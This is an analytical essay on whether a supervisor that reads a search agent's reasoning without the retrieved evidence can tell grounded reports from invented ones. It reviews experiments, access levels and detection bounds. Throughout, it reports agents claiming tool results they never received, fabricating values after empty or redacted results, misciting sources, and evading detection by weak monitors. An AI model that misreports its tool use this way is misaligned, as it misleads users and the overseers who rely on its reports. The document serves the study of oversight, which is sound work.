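# Can a supervisor without access to the retrieved evidence check whether an agent's reasoning is grounded?

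## What the supervisor sees and what it means for reasoning to be grounded

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It queries a search engine, database or document store, reads the results, reasons about them in writing, and repeats this until it has an answer. The best-known examples are the "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and others. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe them as doing in minutes what used to take a person substantial effort.

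A run can contain many queries, and the agent can go wrong at any of them, so developers often add a supervisor. This is a second model or a person that judges the agent's work, steers it, or supplies the reward during training. Some supervisors read everything the agent read, while others read only what the agent wrote. The second kind must rely on the agent's account of the documents, and language models sometimes report findings that appear in none of the documents they read. Researchers disagree about whether such a supervisor can tell a supported finding from an invented one, partly because they have different supervisors in mind.

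### The search loop and the bridge example

Many search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) divides each round into three items: a thought τ, which the model writes for itself; an action α, such as a search query, which the model also writes; and an observation x, the text that the search engine returns. A whole run is the sequence τ₀, α₀, x₀, τ₁, α₁, x₁ and so on, ending with a last thought and an answer. Some agents use tags to separate the model's text from the retrieved text. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the four kinds of block in the output of Search-R1, an agent that learned to search by trial and reward: thinking, search, information and answer. Only the information block comes from outside the model. The retrieval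 environment is whatever produces that block, such as a search engine, a database or a folder of files. *PrimeSeeker* (2026), a paper on training search agents, also uses this term.

Suppose a user asks for the founding year of the company that built a certain bridge. The agent needs two lookups because it cannot search for the company until it knows the name. *PrimeSeeker* bases its whole account of deep search on this pattern, in which the agent identifies an intermediate object and then forms a query that depends on it. The agent notes that it needs the builder's name (τ₀), searches for the bridge (α₀), and gets a page that names the company (x₀). It then decides to look up the company (τ₁) and searches for its history (α₁), but the search returns nothing, so x₁ is empty. The agent then writes, in τ₂, "the page says it was founded in 1923", and answers 1923.

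Suppose this run has a twin with the same question, thoughts and queries. The twin differs only in x₁, which holds a company page that gives 1923 as the founding year. The agent writes "the page says it was founded in 1923" and answers 1923. The twin is fault-free, although the agent writes exactly the same words as in the faulty run.

In each run, the observation x₁ is what the tool returned, and the sentence in τ₂ is a reported observation, meaning what the agent says the tool returned. Some systems already record the two separately. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), where agents search for better programs, the instructions tell each agent that the sources it declares count as its claims, while the platform uses the session log to determine what the agent retrieved and read.

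### Grounded, true, relevant, valid

A claim is grounded when content that the agent actually retrieved supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of support. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The source need not state s explicitly. In the paper's example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. That paragraph supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it does not contain the number 25. Similarly, a company page that mentions a fiftieth anniversary in 1973 would support a founding year of 1923.

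In the faulty bridge run there is no P. If somebody later found a page that gives 1923, the claim would be attributable to that page, but the agent's report would still be ungrounded because the agent never retrieved that page.

Whether an answer is grounded is separate from whether it is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately test only the first, taking the source as given without judging whether it is right. The model may well have learned the correct founding year in training, so that the faulty run ends in a true answer. The twin can end in a false one if whoever wrote the page swapped the digits of 1932. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) give a less contrived case in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. An agent adds up a column of revenue and reports 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750, because the tool returned only half of the rows and gave no sign that any were missing.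 They count the answer as a fabrication because they grade against the correct total, but they also note that such an answer is grounded in the rows the agent received. A supervisor who compared the answer with the log would find that they match.

Groundedness also leaves open where a claim came from. The agent in the twin run might remember 1923 from training, ignore the page, and write the same sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a study of systems that answer from retrieved passages, calls this post-rationalization: the model settles on an answer first and then finds a document that agrees with it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens by changing a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have drawn on memory.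 Six fairly small open models did so for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the method could decide. The figure depends on the size of the change. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, it rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A supervisor can therefore use a log to establish that 1923 has support, but needs an experiment like this one to establish that the support influenced the answer.

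Relevance and logical validity also differ from groundedness. The twin's page might give 1923 for another firm of the same name, in which case the agent could report it accurately and still fail to answer the question. Zhan and colleagues describe the same fault at the planning stage, where an agent on a job search ignores the restriction "full-time"; every listing it then quotes could be genuine. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers grade written reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish validity from groundedness using the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the supplied text gives 1955, the step is ungrounded. If the earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid because it does not follow from them. A reader can check validity from the agent's text alone, whereas groundedness is a relation between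 that text and the x's.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, which makes their results easy to misread. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most papers use "hallucination" for both ungrounded and illogical steps, while others use it only for ungrounded ones, and that "faithfulness" can mean either agreement with the sources or an accurate account of the model's internal process. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methods guide, lists replaying tool calls as a validity check, although a replay tests what the tool returned, which is a matter of grounding.

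### How a reported observation comes to lack support

In the most extreme case, the agent never ran the tool at all. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has an error category for claimed actions that do not appear in the trace. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. These figures are lower bounds, but his test software caused much of the problem. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer together, then ended the run before executing the call. Among the commercial models, 469 traces contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written both together. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of traces under this software and in 93.5% under its own function-calling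 format. The range is therefore weak evidence about models in general, but it does show that an agent may report a result it has not received when nothing forces it to wait. In the bridge example, such an agent would write the second query and the sentence about 1923 together, before the query had run.

The bridge run described above is a different kind of case, because the call went through but the result was empty. Search tools routinely return nothing useful. In Wu and Cardie's *Reasoning Court* (2025), the search tool fetches the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, and if no page matches, it offers up to five similar names. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues built a benchmark in which they forced the model to call a tool, made sure the tool returned nothing usable, and recorded what the model then told the user. Under a prompt like one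 a business might deploy, Gemini 2.5 Flash misreported the outcome in 14.1% of 688 cases. It nearly always did this by asserting a value, but occasionally it invented a reason for withholding one, such as claiming that it could not access account balances when the tool provided exactly that access.

How often the model misreported depended mostly on what the tool returned. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model never misreported. It misreported 8.1% of the time when the tool returned a success status with no data, as in the bridge case, and 45.3% of the time when the tool returned a success status with the value blacked out. Each rate comes from 86 cases, which used simulated tools and fictional records that no model could have memorised. An agent that half remembers a real company can supply a plausible date, so the rate for questions like the bridge one could be quite different.

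An agent can also misreport content that it did receive. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in tool-based answers, gives the example of a model that misreads or swaps a year, answering 2023 when the tool returned 2022. In the bridge example, the page would give 1932 and the agent would write 1923. A supervisor with the log could catch this by comparing the two numbers, if it looked at the right line.

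Finally, the agent can attribute a claim to the wrong source. Zhan and colleagues, whose larger study audits hallucinations across whole research runs, reserve "fabrication" for claims that nothing in the recorded evidence supports. They use "misattribution" when the cited document fails to support the claim, even if another retrieved document does. Suppose the founding year appeared on the page about the bridge, but the agent credited it to the company's page. The evidence would support the date but not the statement that the company's page gives it, and anyone who checked that page would be misled. A citation by itself is weak evidence that the agent took a claim from the source. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they had answered from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages. The substitution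 had removed the original value from every passage, so each of those citations pointed to a text that stated something else.

### Levels of access

A supervisor's view is everything it receives about a run. Views differ in how much of the sequence of τ, α and x they include, and in whether the supervisor can look for information outside the sequence.

| Level of access | What the supervisor can read or do | What that yields in the faulty bridge run |
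|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The question and the final answer | "1923" |
| Reasoning and summaries | Also the agent's thoughts, queries and summaries | Also "the page says it was founded in 1923" |
| Recorded tool outputs | Also every observation in the log | Also the empty result |
| A few queries | Can also open a source or repeat a search for selected claims | Also a fresh search for the company's history |
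| Full access | Can query the retrieval environment as freely as the agent | A repeat of the whole run, and a search for the true founding year |

Training often supervises only the answer, because a program can compare it with a stored answer using very little computation. But a correct answer may rest on unsupported knowledge, and *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) points out that the reward then reinforces a flawed search. Gurram's data give a rough idea of how much an answer-only check misses. He scored 1,040 traces twice with the same automatic checker, first on the values in the answer alone and then on the tool calls and their effects as well. The answer-only check accepted 49.4% of the traces, and the full check accepted 41.5%. His checker had the results the tools should have returned, which most supervisors lack.

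The reasoning-only supervisor is one level up and sees the agent's own words but no raw tool output. Even if the agent quotes a sentence from a page in its reasoning, the supervisor sees only the agent's version of that sentence. Not every provider exposes even this much. Zhan and colleagues had to leave Grok out of part of their comparison because its web interface hides the planning stage.

A log-reading supervisor also sees the observations but cannot query anything. The judge in *Reasoning Court*, for example, receives the question, two agents' answers, and both complete runs, including the retrieved text. It then picks the better-supported answer without running a search. One of the tests that Zhou and colleagues use also needs this level of access, because the judge has to read a block of retrieved text alongside the thought that follows it. Log-reading supervisors can establish whether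 a claim is grounded, but they cannot easily notice that half of the rows are missing. If they know a founding year themselves, they know it from memory, as the agent may.

With a few queries, the supervisor can make an evidence check, a limited test of one claim against a source or a record of the retrieval. With full access, it can replay the run. Gurram reproduced all 10,396 logged tool results by replaying them, but his tools were simulators that give the same output for the same input. On the live web, a page can change between the agent's visit and the supervisor's, and a search that found nothing for the agent may later return results.

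The phrase "never touches the retrieval environment" fits the first three rows of the table equally well. A supervisor that reads logs can catch the faulty bridge run, because it sees the empty result and only has to notice it. The claim that a reasoning-only supervisor can catch it is highly contentious. Supervisors can also be restricted in other ways. In *AgentDiscover*, the supervising agent sees the search traces and their outcomes, but its designers hide the program that scores them.

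There are three positions on whether a supervisor can oversee an agent by reading only its reasoning. The first is that careful reading is sufficient. The second is that it can never be sufficient, because an invented observation can read exactly like a supported one. The third is that a small amount of access to the evidence solves most of this problem, provided the supervisor has what *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that direct other agents, calls "the ability to go and look before deciding".

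## The case for supervising the reasoning without the evidence

The first position is easier to find in working systems than in arguments. Several teams have, for practical reasons, built supervisors that read what the agents write but not the documents they retrieve. In its strongest form, the position is that most of what goes wrong in a long run shows in the reasoning, for example as a bad plan, a conclusion that does not follow, or a search that ends too early, even if the supervisor cannot verify every observation. On this view, a supervisor that corrects these faults will improve the answers, and giving it the documents as well would add cost and risk for little gain.

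### Cost and context length

Retrieved text is long, and language models tend to overlook details in long inputs. *Advancing Multi-Agent RAG Systems with Minimalist Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding which US presidents had previously been governors, where a single agent would have to collect material on every president in one context. The paper's system, Mujica, divides the work between a planner, which breaks the question into subquestions, and a worker, which searches, reads the passages and sends back a short answer. In one example, the user asks whether the directors of two films share a nationality. For the first film, the worker retrieves four facts, selects the one that names the director, and answers "Pandiraj". The planner receives the two directors' names, asks for their citizenship, receives "India" and "Russia", and answers no.

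The planner's restricted view is part of the system's formal definition. Let q be the question, qᵢ the i-th subquestion, aᵢ its answer, Cᵢ the passages retrieved for it, and I the instructions. The probability of the final answer a is then

P(a | q, I, C) = ∏ᵢ P(qᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁, q₁…qᵢ₋₁, q, I) · ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | qᵢ, Cᵢ, I).

The first product describes the planner and the second describes the worker. The passages Cᵢ occur only in the second, so the documents can affect the planner's choices only through the worker's answers. The planner sees slightly less than the reasoning-and-summaries level allows, because it doesn't see the worker's thoughts either. In each round it judges whether it has enough information to answer the question, relying only on the worker's answers.

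Surplus text can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Talk to Right Specialists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built 64 agents, each holding one category of Wikipedia pages, and a server that questions the agents and reads their replies. When the server put every question to all 64, it answered 67.76% correctly and took 72.91 seconds on average. When an oracle picked the agents with relevant pages, it reached 83.02% in 12.97 seconds. The same model, Qwen-Plus, scored 74.55% from memory alone, so reading all the replies made it less accurate than using no retrieval. However, the surplus came from agents without relevant pages. The experiment does not test a supervisor that opens only the page behind each claim, which would have much less to read.

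*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens (the units of text that models process) supervision uses. Its SupervisorAgent watches other agents and is called after an explicit error, at regular intervals, when an agent repeats itself, or when an observation exceeds 3,000 characters. On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require tools, adding the supervisor cut total token use by 29.68% while the success rate stayed at 50.91%. That total includes the supervisor's own tokens, which averaged 15.45% of it.

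This shows that supervision can save more than it uses, but SupervisorAgent sees much more than the agent's reasoning. It reads raw observations, shortens long ones, and can call another agent to check facts. Without the shortening, the saving fell to 15.96%, so nearly half of it depended on the supervisor reading the tool output. Lin and colleagues also found that too much shortening can harm performance, because page structure and signs of truncation are useful to the agent. A supervisor that reads only summaries can miss the same signals, including the sign that half of a table is missing.

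### Judging from outside

A supervisor that reads the same documents as the agent may reach the same mistaken conclusion, while one that stays out of the detail can notice that the work is going badly. In *STAR-PólyaMath*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor on this principle for competition mathematics. A Reasoner works through a problem step by step, a Verifier challenges each step, and a supervisor called the Meta-Strategist decides whether to continue, return to an earlier step, make a new plan or give up. The Meta-Strategist is not allowed to write proofs or run code. Its instructions compare it to a PhD adviser and include the line "Read the situation, not the math." It looks for signs of trouble such as the Verifier repeatedly raising the same concern, and it treats a long debate without agreement as a hint that the plan rests on a false conjecture.

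In one of the competition problems, the correct answer was 1/2, but the Reasoner set out to prove a bound that would have made it 3/4. The Verifier objected, and the Reasoner then ran out of time on three attempts. The Meta-Strategist concluded from this record that the bound was false, whereas the Reasoner had treated it as only unproved, and it barred further plans built on 3/4. The next plan reached 1/2. GPT-5.5, the model behind all three roles, had solved the problem in only one of eight runs on its own. Here a supervisor rejected a false claim without checking the mathematics, which is about the best evidence for the first position.

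The average effect is less certain. In tests with the cheaper GPT-5.2, removing the Meta-Strategist lowered the score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from 75.00 to 33.33 and the score on Apex 2025, a set of twelve especially hard problems, from 52.08 to 41.67. Removing it made no difference on the Putnam competition or the easier AIME. The Olympiad has only six problems, and each system attempted them four times. A Meta-Strategist without memory of its earlier interventions scored 25.00 on the Olympiad, lower than the system with no Meta-Strategist, so gaps of a few points probably mean little.

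It is doubtful that this carries over to search agents, for two reasons. First, the Meta-Strategist mostly reads the other models' output, along with partial results from computations that ran out of time. Its main signal in the example came from the Verifier, which had read the full argument and could run code, so it was relying on a model with access to the evidence. Second, the system works on mathematics without internet access, and a careful reader can check a proof from the proof itself. The same reader couldn't use a search agent's reasoning alone to check a fact such as when a company was founded.

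A supervisor that doesn't see the agent's material may still not be independent of the agent. All three roles in STAR-PólyaMath run on one model, and so do Mujica's planner and worker, so each supervisor probably shares its agents' blind spots. In STAR-PólyaMath, switching the supervisor, called the Meta-Strategist, to Claude Opus 4.7 while keeping GPT-5.5 in the other two roles lowered the Apex score from 93.75 to 58.33. GPT-5.5 scored 80.21 with no supervisor. Opus is much weaker on these problems by itself, so the swap changed the supervisor's ability as well as its independence, but the result suggests that a supervisor can make a capable agent worse.

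A supervisor can also be limited to keeping agents on course. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes such a supervisor in Station, a simulated research community of six agents. The agents received the research question of a published paper, without its results or any web access, and had to rediscover its findings. The supervisor approved each agent's proposal, held the agent to it for at least 60 ticks (a tick is one turn by every agent), and refused nearly all requests to change direction. It could not suggest directions. In a separate reflection step every 50 ticks, each agent had to criticise its own work as an outside expert would.

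When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the reflection step on one task, the agents recovered 57.9% of the paper's eleven sub-discoveries instead of 75.8%, a loss of about two findings, averaged over three runs. Projects also became shorter, averaging 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0, and the agents lost most on findings that required them to build on earlier results. Because the two mechanisms were removed together, it is unknown how much the supervisor contributed on its own.

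Station is also a weaker example of reasoning-only supervision than it first appears, because the supervisor can read the agents' experiment submissions, papers and shared files. That puts it close to the log-reading level, although it cannot run experiments and its instructions discourage it from spending much time on the details. The ablation supports the idea that a supervisor can improve persistence without examining the results closely. It does not show whether the supervisor would have noticed an invented result, which its instructions hardly address.

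### Planted instructions and private documents

Retrieved text may contain instructions planted for a language model to follow. A supervisor that never reads the text cannot follow them directly, and may be better able to notice that an agent has started doing something unrelated to its task. Ordinary errors can also corrupt an agent's context, and Lin and colleagues list wrong, irrelevant and outdated tool data among the causes.

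The amount of protection depends on what the agent passes to the supervisor. Mujica's worker sends back a name or a country, which leaves little room for an instruction. A supervisor that reads pages of an agent's reasoning also reads whatever the agent has copied into it. In STAR-PólyaMath, the program that controls the run reads only designated verdict fields, so a stray phrase in the reasoning cannot trigger a change of plan. Neither measure protects against a planted falsehood, because if a page names the wrong director, the worker can still pass that name on.

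In some settings the supervisor is not allowed to see the documents. Companies often keep contracts, incident reports and partner data in separate departments, under rules that forbid pooling them. *Talk to Right Specialists* presents RIRS, a system designed for such cases. Each agent divides its documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors, and uploads only the average of each group to a server. The server compares a question with these averages to decide which agents to ask. It then labels each reply as fully, partly or not addressing the question, and rewrites the question to cover what is still missing. The server therefore supervises at the reasoning-and-summaries level, although the replies are supposed to come with evidence.

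The effect on accuracy varied. On four sets of questions about Wikipedia, a single agent with all the documents in one place did better than RIRS, by 82.61% to 80.05% on the simplest set and by 75.85% to 65.78% on one that requires several steps (both with Qwen-Plus). On a collection of news articles, RIRS did better, by 84.75% to 81.80%. Where the rules forbid pooling the documents, this comparison doesn't matter, because the supervisor has to work without them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could still return misleading replies. To guard against this, they require replies to be backed by evidence, filter them through the server's evaluator, and let the server declare a question unanswerable. They also acknowledge that the uploaded averages reveal something about the private documents, especially to someone who probes the system repeatedly.

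### Reasoning Court

Wu and Cardie (April 2025) give the most detailed figures on what a judge can do without searching. Their judge reads and compares the logs of two agents' separate runs on the same question, so it has more access than the first position requires. It is supposed to check that each agent's reasoning rests only on the evidence and contains no logical errors, unsupported assumptions or hallucinations. If both answers are inadequate, it writes its own from the evidence or, if necessary, from memory.

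An example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia pages, shows the kind of error the judge catches. Two agents had to determine whether two people were both television writers. Both agents retrieved the relevant career details. One inferred that a man who had worked in television production must also have been a writer, while the other noted that the source described only one of the two people as a writer. The judge identified the faulty inference and chose the second agent's answer.

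Wu and Cardie counted how often the judge ended with the correct answer in three situations on HotpotQA and FEVER. The task in FEVER is to determine whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to decide.

| Situation | FEVER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One agent right, the other wrong | 80 of 95 | 48 of 53 |
| Both wrong with different answers, or both empty | 5 of 34 | 10 of 143 |
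| Both wrong with the same answer | 1 of 88 | 0 of 115 |

When only one agent was right, the judge chose the correct answer 84.2% of the time on FEVER and 90.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two answers. When the agents agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never rejected it. On HotpotQA, such cases were more than twice as common as cases in which only one agent was right. The judge had access to the observations, so lack of access to the log cannot explain the failure. It seems to need a disagreement to direct its attention, and since both agents and the judge ran on the same model, they may have been prone to accepting the same mistakes. The counts come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time, and a current model might overturn more shared errors.

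Even when the agents disagreed, the judge did not always choose correctly. One FEVER claim was that *The Road to El Dorado* stars Jim Cummings. One agent performed an extra lookup, found that Cummings voices Hernán Cortés, and concluded that the claim was supported. The other missed this and answered that there was too little information. The judge chose the second agent's answer, although the first agent's finding was in the record. Wu and Cardie suggest that the word "stars" may have confused the judge, but they also note that, in general, the judge can favour an incomplete search if the reasoning contains no obvious mistake.

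The judge raised the share of exactly correct answers by 6.0 percentage points on HotpotQA, 4.0 on FEVER and 5.6 on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the system reached 42.2%, 74.0% and 36.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached 48%, 73% and 42% in a single run on 100 questions from each set.

A judge that saw only the final answers did worse, with 37.4%, 66.6% and 31.0% on GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that reading the runs helps, but the answer-only judge also couldn't write its own answer, so access to the runs was not the only difference between the judges. Wu and Cardie did not test a judge that reads the agents' thoughts with the observations removed, which would have shown what the reasoning alone contributes.

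### Answer quality and grounding

These experiments all measure matches with a stored answer, marks for proofs, rediscovered findings or token use. None of them tests whether a reported observation agrees with what the tool returned. In one HotpotQA case, both agents identified the actor as Eugene Levy but failed to find his co-star in the film *Armed and Dangerous*. The judge supplied the right name, John Candy, partly from what it remembered from training. Wu and Cardie reasonably count this as a success, but the answer goes beyond what the agents found, and the supervisor itself added the unsupported part.

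FEVER comes closer to measuring grounding, because an agent loses marks if it claims support or refutation when Wikipedia has too little evidence. The news benchmark for RIRS includes questions that the system should decline to answer. These made up 0.93% of the questions that RIRS treated as answerable, compared with 1.19% for the single agent with all the documents. Both measures still score the verdict on the question as a whole, and an agent can reach the right verdict even if it misreports a page along the way.

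Defenders of reasoning-only supervision can accept all this and reply that prevention matters more than detection. An agent often invents an observation because it is missing information, and the information is often missing because of a mistake in the agent's reasoning, such as asking the wrong question, stopping after one failed search, or treating an assumption as a finding. In the bridge example, a supervisor might notice that the agent had searched only once for the company's history and tell it to try another query before answering. If that query finds the right page, the agent has no need to invent a founding year. The supervisor would have prevented an ungrounded answer without knowing that the first search found nothing.

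Some results fit this reply. When Wu and Cardie gave their FEVER agents better instructions on how to reason and search, the agents' accuracy rose from 64.8% to 70.0% before any judge was involved. The judge then added 4.0 points, compared with 0.8 under the old instructions. When RIRS used a stronger model on the server but kept a small one, LLaMA-3.1-8B, in the agents that read the documents, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 58.69% to 69.33%. Using the stronger model in every role gave 75.63%, so the better supervisor closed about 63% of the gap without seeing any of the collections. However, part of that gain may have come from the stronger model's memory, because the system answers without documents when it judges that the agents cannot help.

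We do not yet know how many ungrounded answers such supervision prevents. Measuring this would require running the same agents on the same questions with and without the supervisor, and scoring each reported observation against the log. The reply also covers only faults that leave a trace in the agent's text. If the agent writes "the page says it was founded in 1923" after an apparently sensible search, the supervisor has no reason to send it back, even if the page does not exist.

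## The case that unsupported observations cannot be detected this way

The second position is that reading the agent's reasoning can never be enough. This can be proved in a few lines for cases where a faulty run and an honest one look the same to the supervisor. Most of the disagreement is about how often an invented observation looks the same as a real one, which is harder to establish.

### Identical views

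Let V(r) be the supervisor's view of a run r. The supervisor reads the view and either flags the run as faulty or lets it pass. Its verdict may be partly random, so let f(v) be the probability that it flags a run whose view is v. The function f reflects everything the supervisor brings to the task, including its intelligence, training, instructions and prior knowledge of the subject.

Take a faulty run r and a fault-free run r₀ that give the supervisor the same view, so that V(r) = V(r₀). The supervisor flags the faulty run with probability f(V(r)) and the fault-free run with probability f(V(r₀)). These are the same number, because the function receives the same input. Paired discrimination, written Δ, measures how well a judge separates such pairs. It is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the matching fault-free runs. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags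 both kinds equally often scores 0. For identical views,

Δ = f(V(r)) − f(V(r₀)) = 0.

In a finite test, a judge with random verdicts may score slightly above or below zero by chance.

The bridge run and its twin are such a pair for a reasoning-only supervisor, because they differ only in the result of the second search, x₁, which the supervisor cannot see. It will pass both runs if it is trusting and flag both if it is suspicious. A supervisor that remembers the true founding year as 1932 will also flag both, although the agent in the twin run reported its page accurately. A more capable model has a different f, but the difference in f between the two runs is still zero. The proof does not apply to a log-reading supervisor, because its views of the two runs differ.

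Adding more supervisors does not help if they all depend on the same text. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove this for a chain of judges in which each one receives only what the previous one passes on, so later judges have no finer information than the first. The result does not cover judges that see a trace of the retrieval. Mason and Anand's main theorem concerns whether a question has an answer at all, which is not quite the same as grounding, and it assumes that checking the fabrication would take more resources than the supervisor has. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which makes the honest and fabricated cases look identical.

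Training the supervisor on labelled examples can help with other kinds of hallucination, but not when its views of two runs are identical. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a largely negative result for detectors trained only on correct statements, showing that their task is as hard as identifying a language from samples of it. Detection becomes possible in the limit if the detector also gets examples labelled as incorrect. But that detector classifies statements, each of which is either correct or incorrect. In the bridge pair, the same statement is grounded in one run and ungrounded in the other, so no collection of labelled statements can tell the two runs apart.

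A capable supervisor may at least recognise that it cannot tell. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested models on pairs of agent logs that were byte-for-byte identical but came from faults at different steps. The models had to name the step where the fault began or answer that the evidence was insufficient. Naming a step was always unsupported, even when the guess was right. The instructions stated the rule for abstaining, but on the more detailed of these logs Claude Opus 5 still named a step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. When told to eliminate rival explanations before answering, Opus never named a step, but DeepSeek and Qwen still always did. The test was about where a fault began, not whether a report was grounded, but a supervisor that reads only the bridge agent's reasoning faces a similar choice.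 If it abstains, it has to abstain on the honest twin too, so someone still has to look at the evidence.

### Views that are nearly the same

Two real runs rarely match word for word, so the argument needs a version for views that are merely similar. Take all the grounded reports in some collection, and let P(v) be the share of them that give the supervisor the view v. Let Q(v) be the corresponding share for the unsupported reports. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set A of views:

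TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σᵥ |Q(v) − P(v)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no view can come from both.

The supervisor flags unsupported reports at the rate Σ f(v)Q(v) and grounded ones at the rate Σ f(v)P(v), so the gap between the rates is Σ f(v)[Q(v) − P(v)]. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the supervisor makes this sum as large as possible by flagging every view for which Q(v) is greater than P(v) and passing the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so for every supervisor

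flag rate on unsupported reports − flag rate on grounded reports ≤ TV(P, Q).

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the same inequality to software meant to detect AI-written essays. If one student's writing is at distance 0.05 from the AI's, and the false-alarm rate must be below 1% for every student, the software can catch at most 6% of the AI-written essays.

To illustrate the bound, suppose search agents introduce a finding with "the page says" in 80% of grounded reports and 70% of unsupported ones, write "it appears that" in the rest, and leave no other clue. The total variation (TV) distance between the two kinds of report is then 0.1. The best a supervisor can do is flag "it appears that", which catches 30% of the unsupported reports and wrongly flags 20% of the grounded ones. If both kinds are equally common, the supervisor is wrong 45% of the time,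 compared with 50% for a coin toss. This matches the lowest possible error rate, ½(1 − TV), given in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which is also about detecting AI text.

Fabrications are usually much rarer than grounded reports, which makes the supervisor's position worse. Suppose the distance is 0.1, the agent fabricates 5% of its reports, and the supervisor wrongly flags 5% of the grounded ones. It can then flag at most 15% of the fabrications. Out of 10,000 reports, 500 are fabricated, and the supervisor flags at most 75 of these. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 grounded reports. At most 75 of its 550 flags are correct, a precision of about 14%, and at least 425 fabrications get through. A stricter or looser supervisor faces the following limits at the same distance:

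| Grounded reports flagged | Fabrications flagged, at most | Share of flags that are correct, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 37% |
| 5% | 15% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | 7% |

The first row describes an agent that uses a telltale phrase in a tenth of its fabrications and nowhere else. A supervisor that looks for this phrase is right every time it flags a report, but it misses the other nine tenths of the fabrications. A small distance therefore limits how many fabrications any supervisor can catch, although some flags can still be useful.

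We do not know the distance for real search agents. Garland points out that a weak classifier does not prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might exist. So even if many reasoning-only supervisors failed, that would not prove the second position for real runs, but a single successful one would show that the distance is large for the runs it judged.

The distance also depends on the questions. If an agent fabricates mostly when users ask about obscure companies, a supervisor can beat chance by distrusting every answer about an obscure company. But it would still flag the faulty bridge run and its twin equally often. This strategy helps the supervisor choose which reports to check, but it provides no evidence that a particular report is ungrounded. Paired discrimination excludes this strategy because both runs in a pair start from the same question.

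A supervisor can learn more from many reports than from one. Garland cites a result that reliable detection at distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about 100 for a distance of 0.1, but those samples must all come from the same source. If an agent fabricates 5% of its reports, its output is at a distance of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 from that of an agent that never fabricates, and detection takes on the order of 40,000 samples. Even then, the supervisor would know that the agent fabricates some reports, but not which ones to reject.

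### The support-desk experiment

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how a judge's scores change when the judge cannot see a fault. An agent at a simulated support desk handles refund requests with seven tools. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, and either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case. Its reply to the customer may state only what the tools returned.

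A script that follows this procedure produced the fault-free runs. Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one thing in a fault-free run and replaying it in the simulator, so every faulty run had a known fault and a fault-free counterpart. The judges read 400 runs, 100 fault-free and 50 with each of six faults. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The step judge also saw every thought, tool call and observation, with an instruction to check each step. Both judges used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives each judge's recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged), followed by its paired discrimination.

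| Fault | Change to the run | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that does not exist | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Skipped check | Pays the refund without confirming eligibility | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Ignored observation | Refunds an amount that the eligibility check did not authorise | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
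| Early stop | Stops before acting and sends a holding message | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

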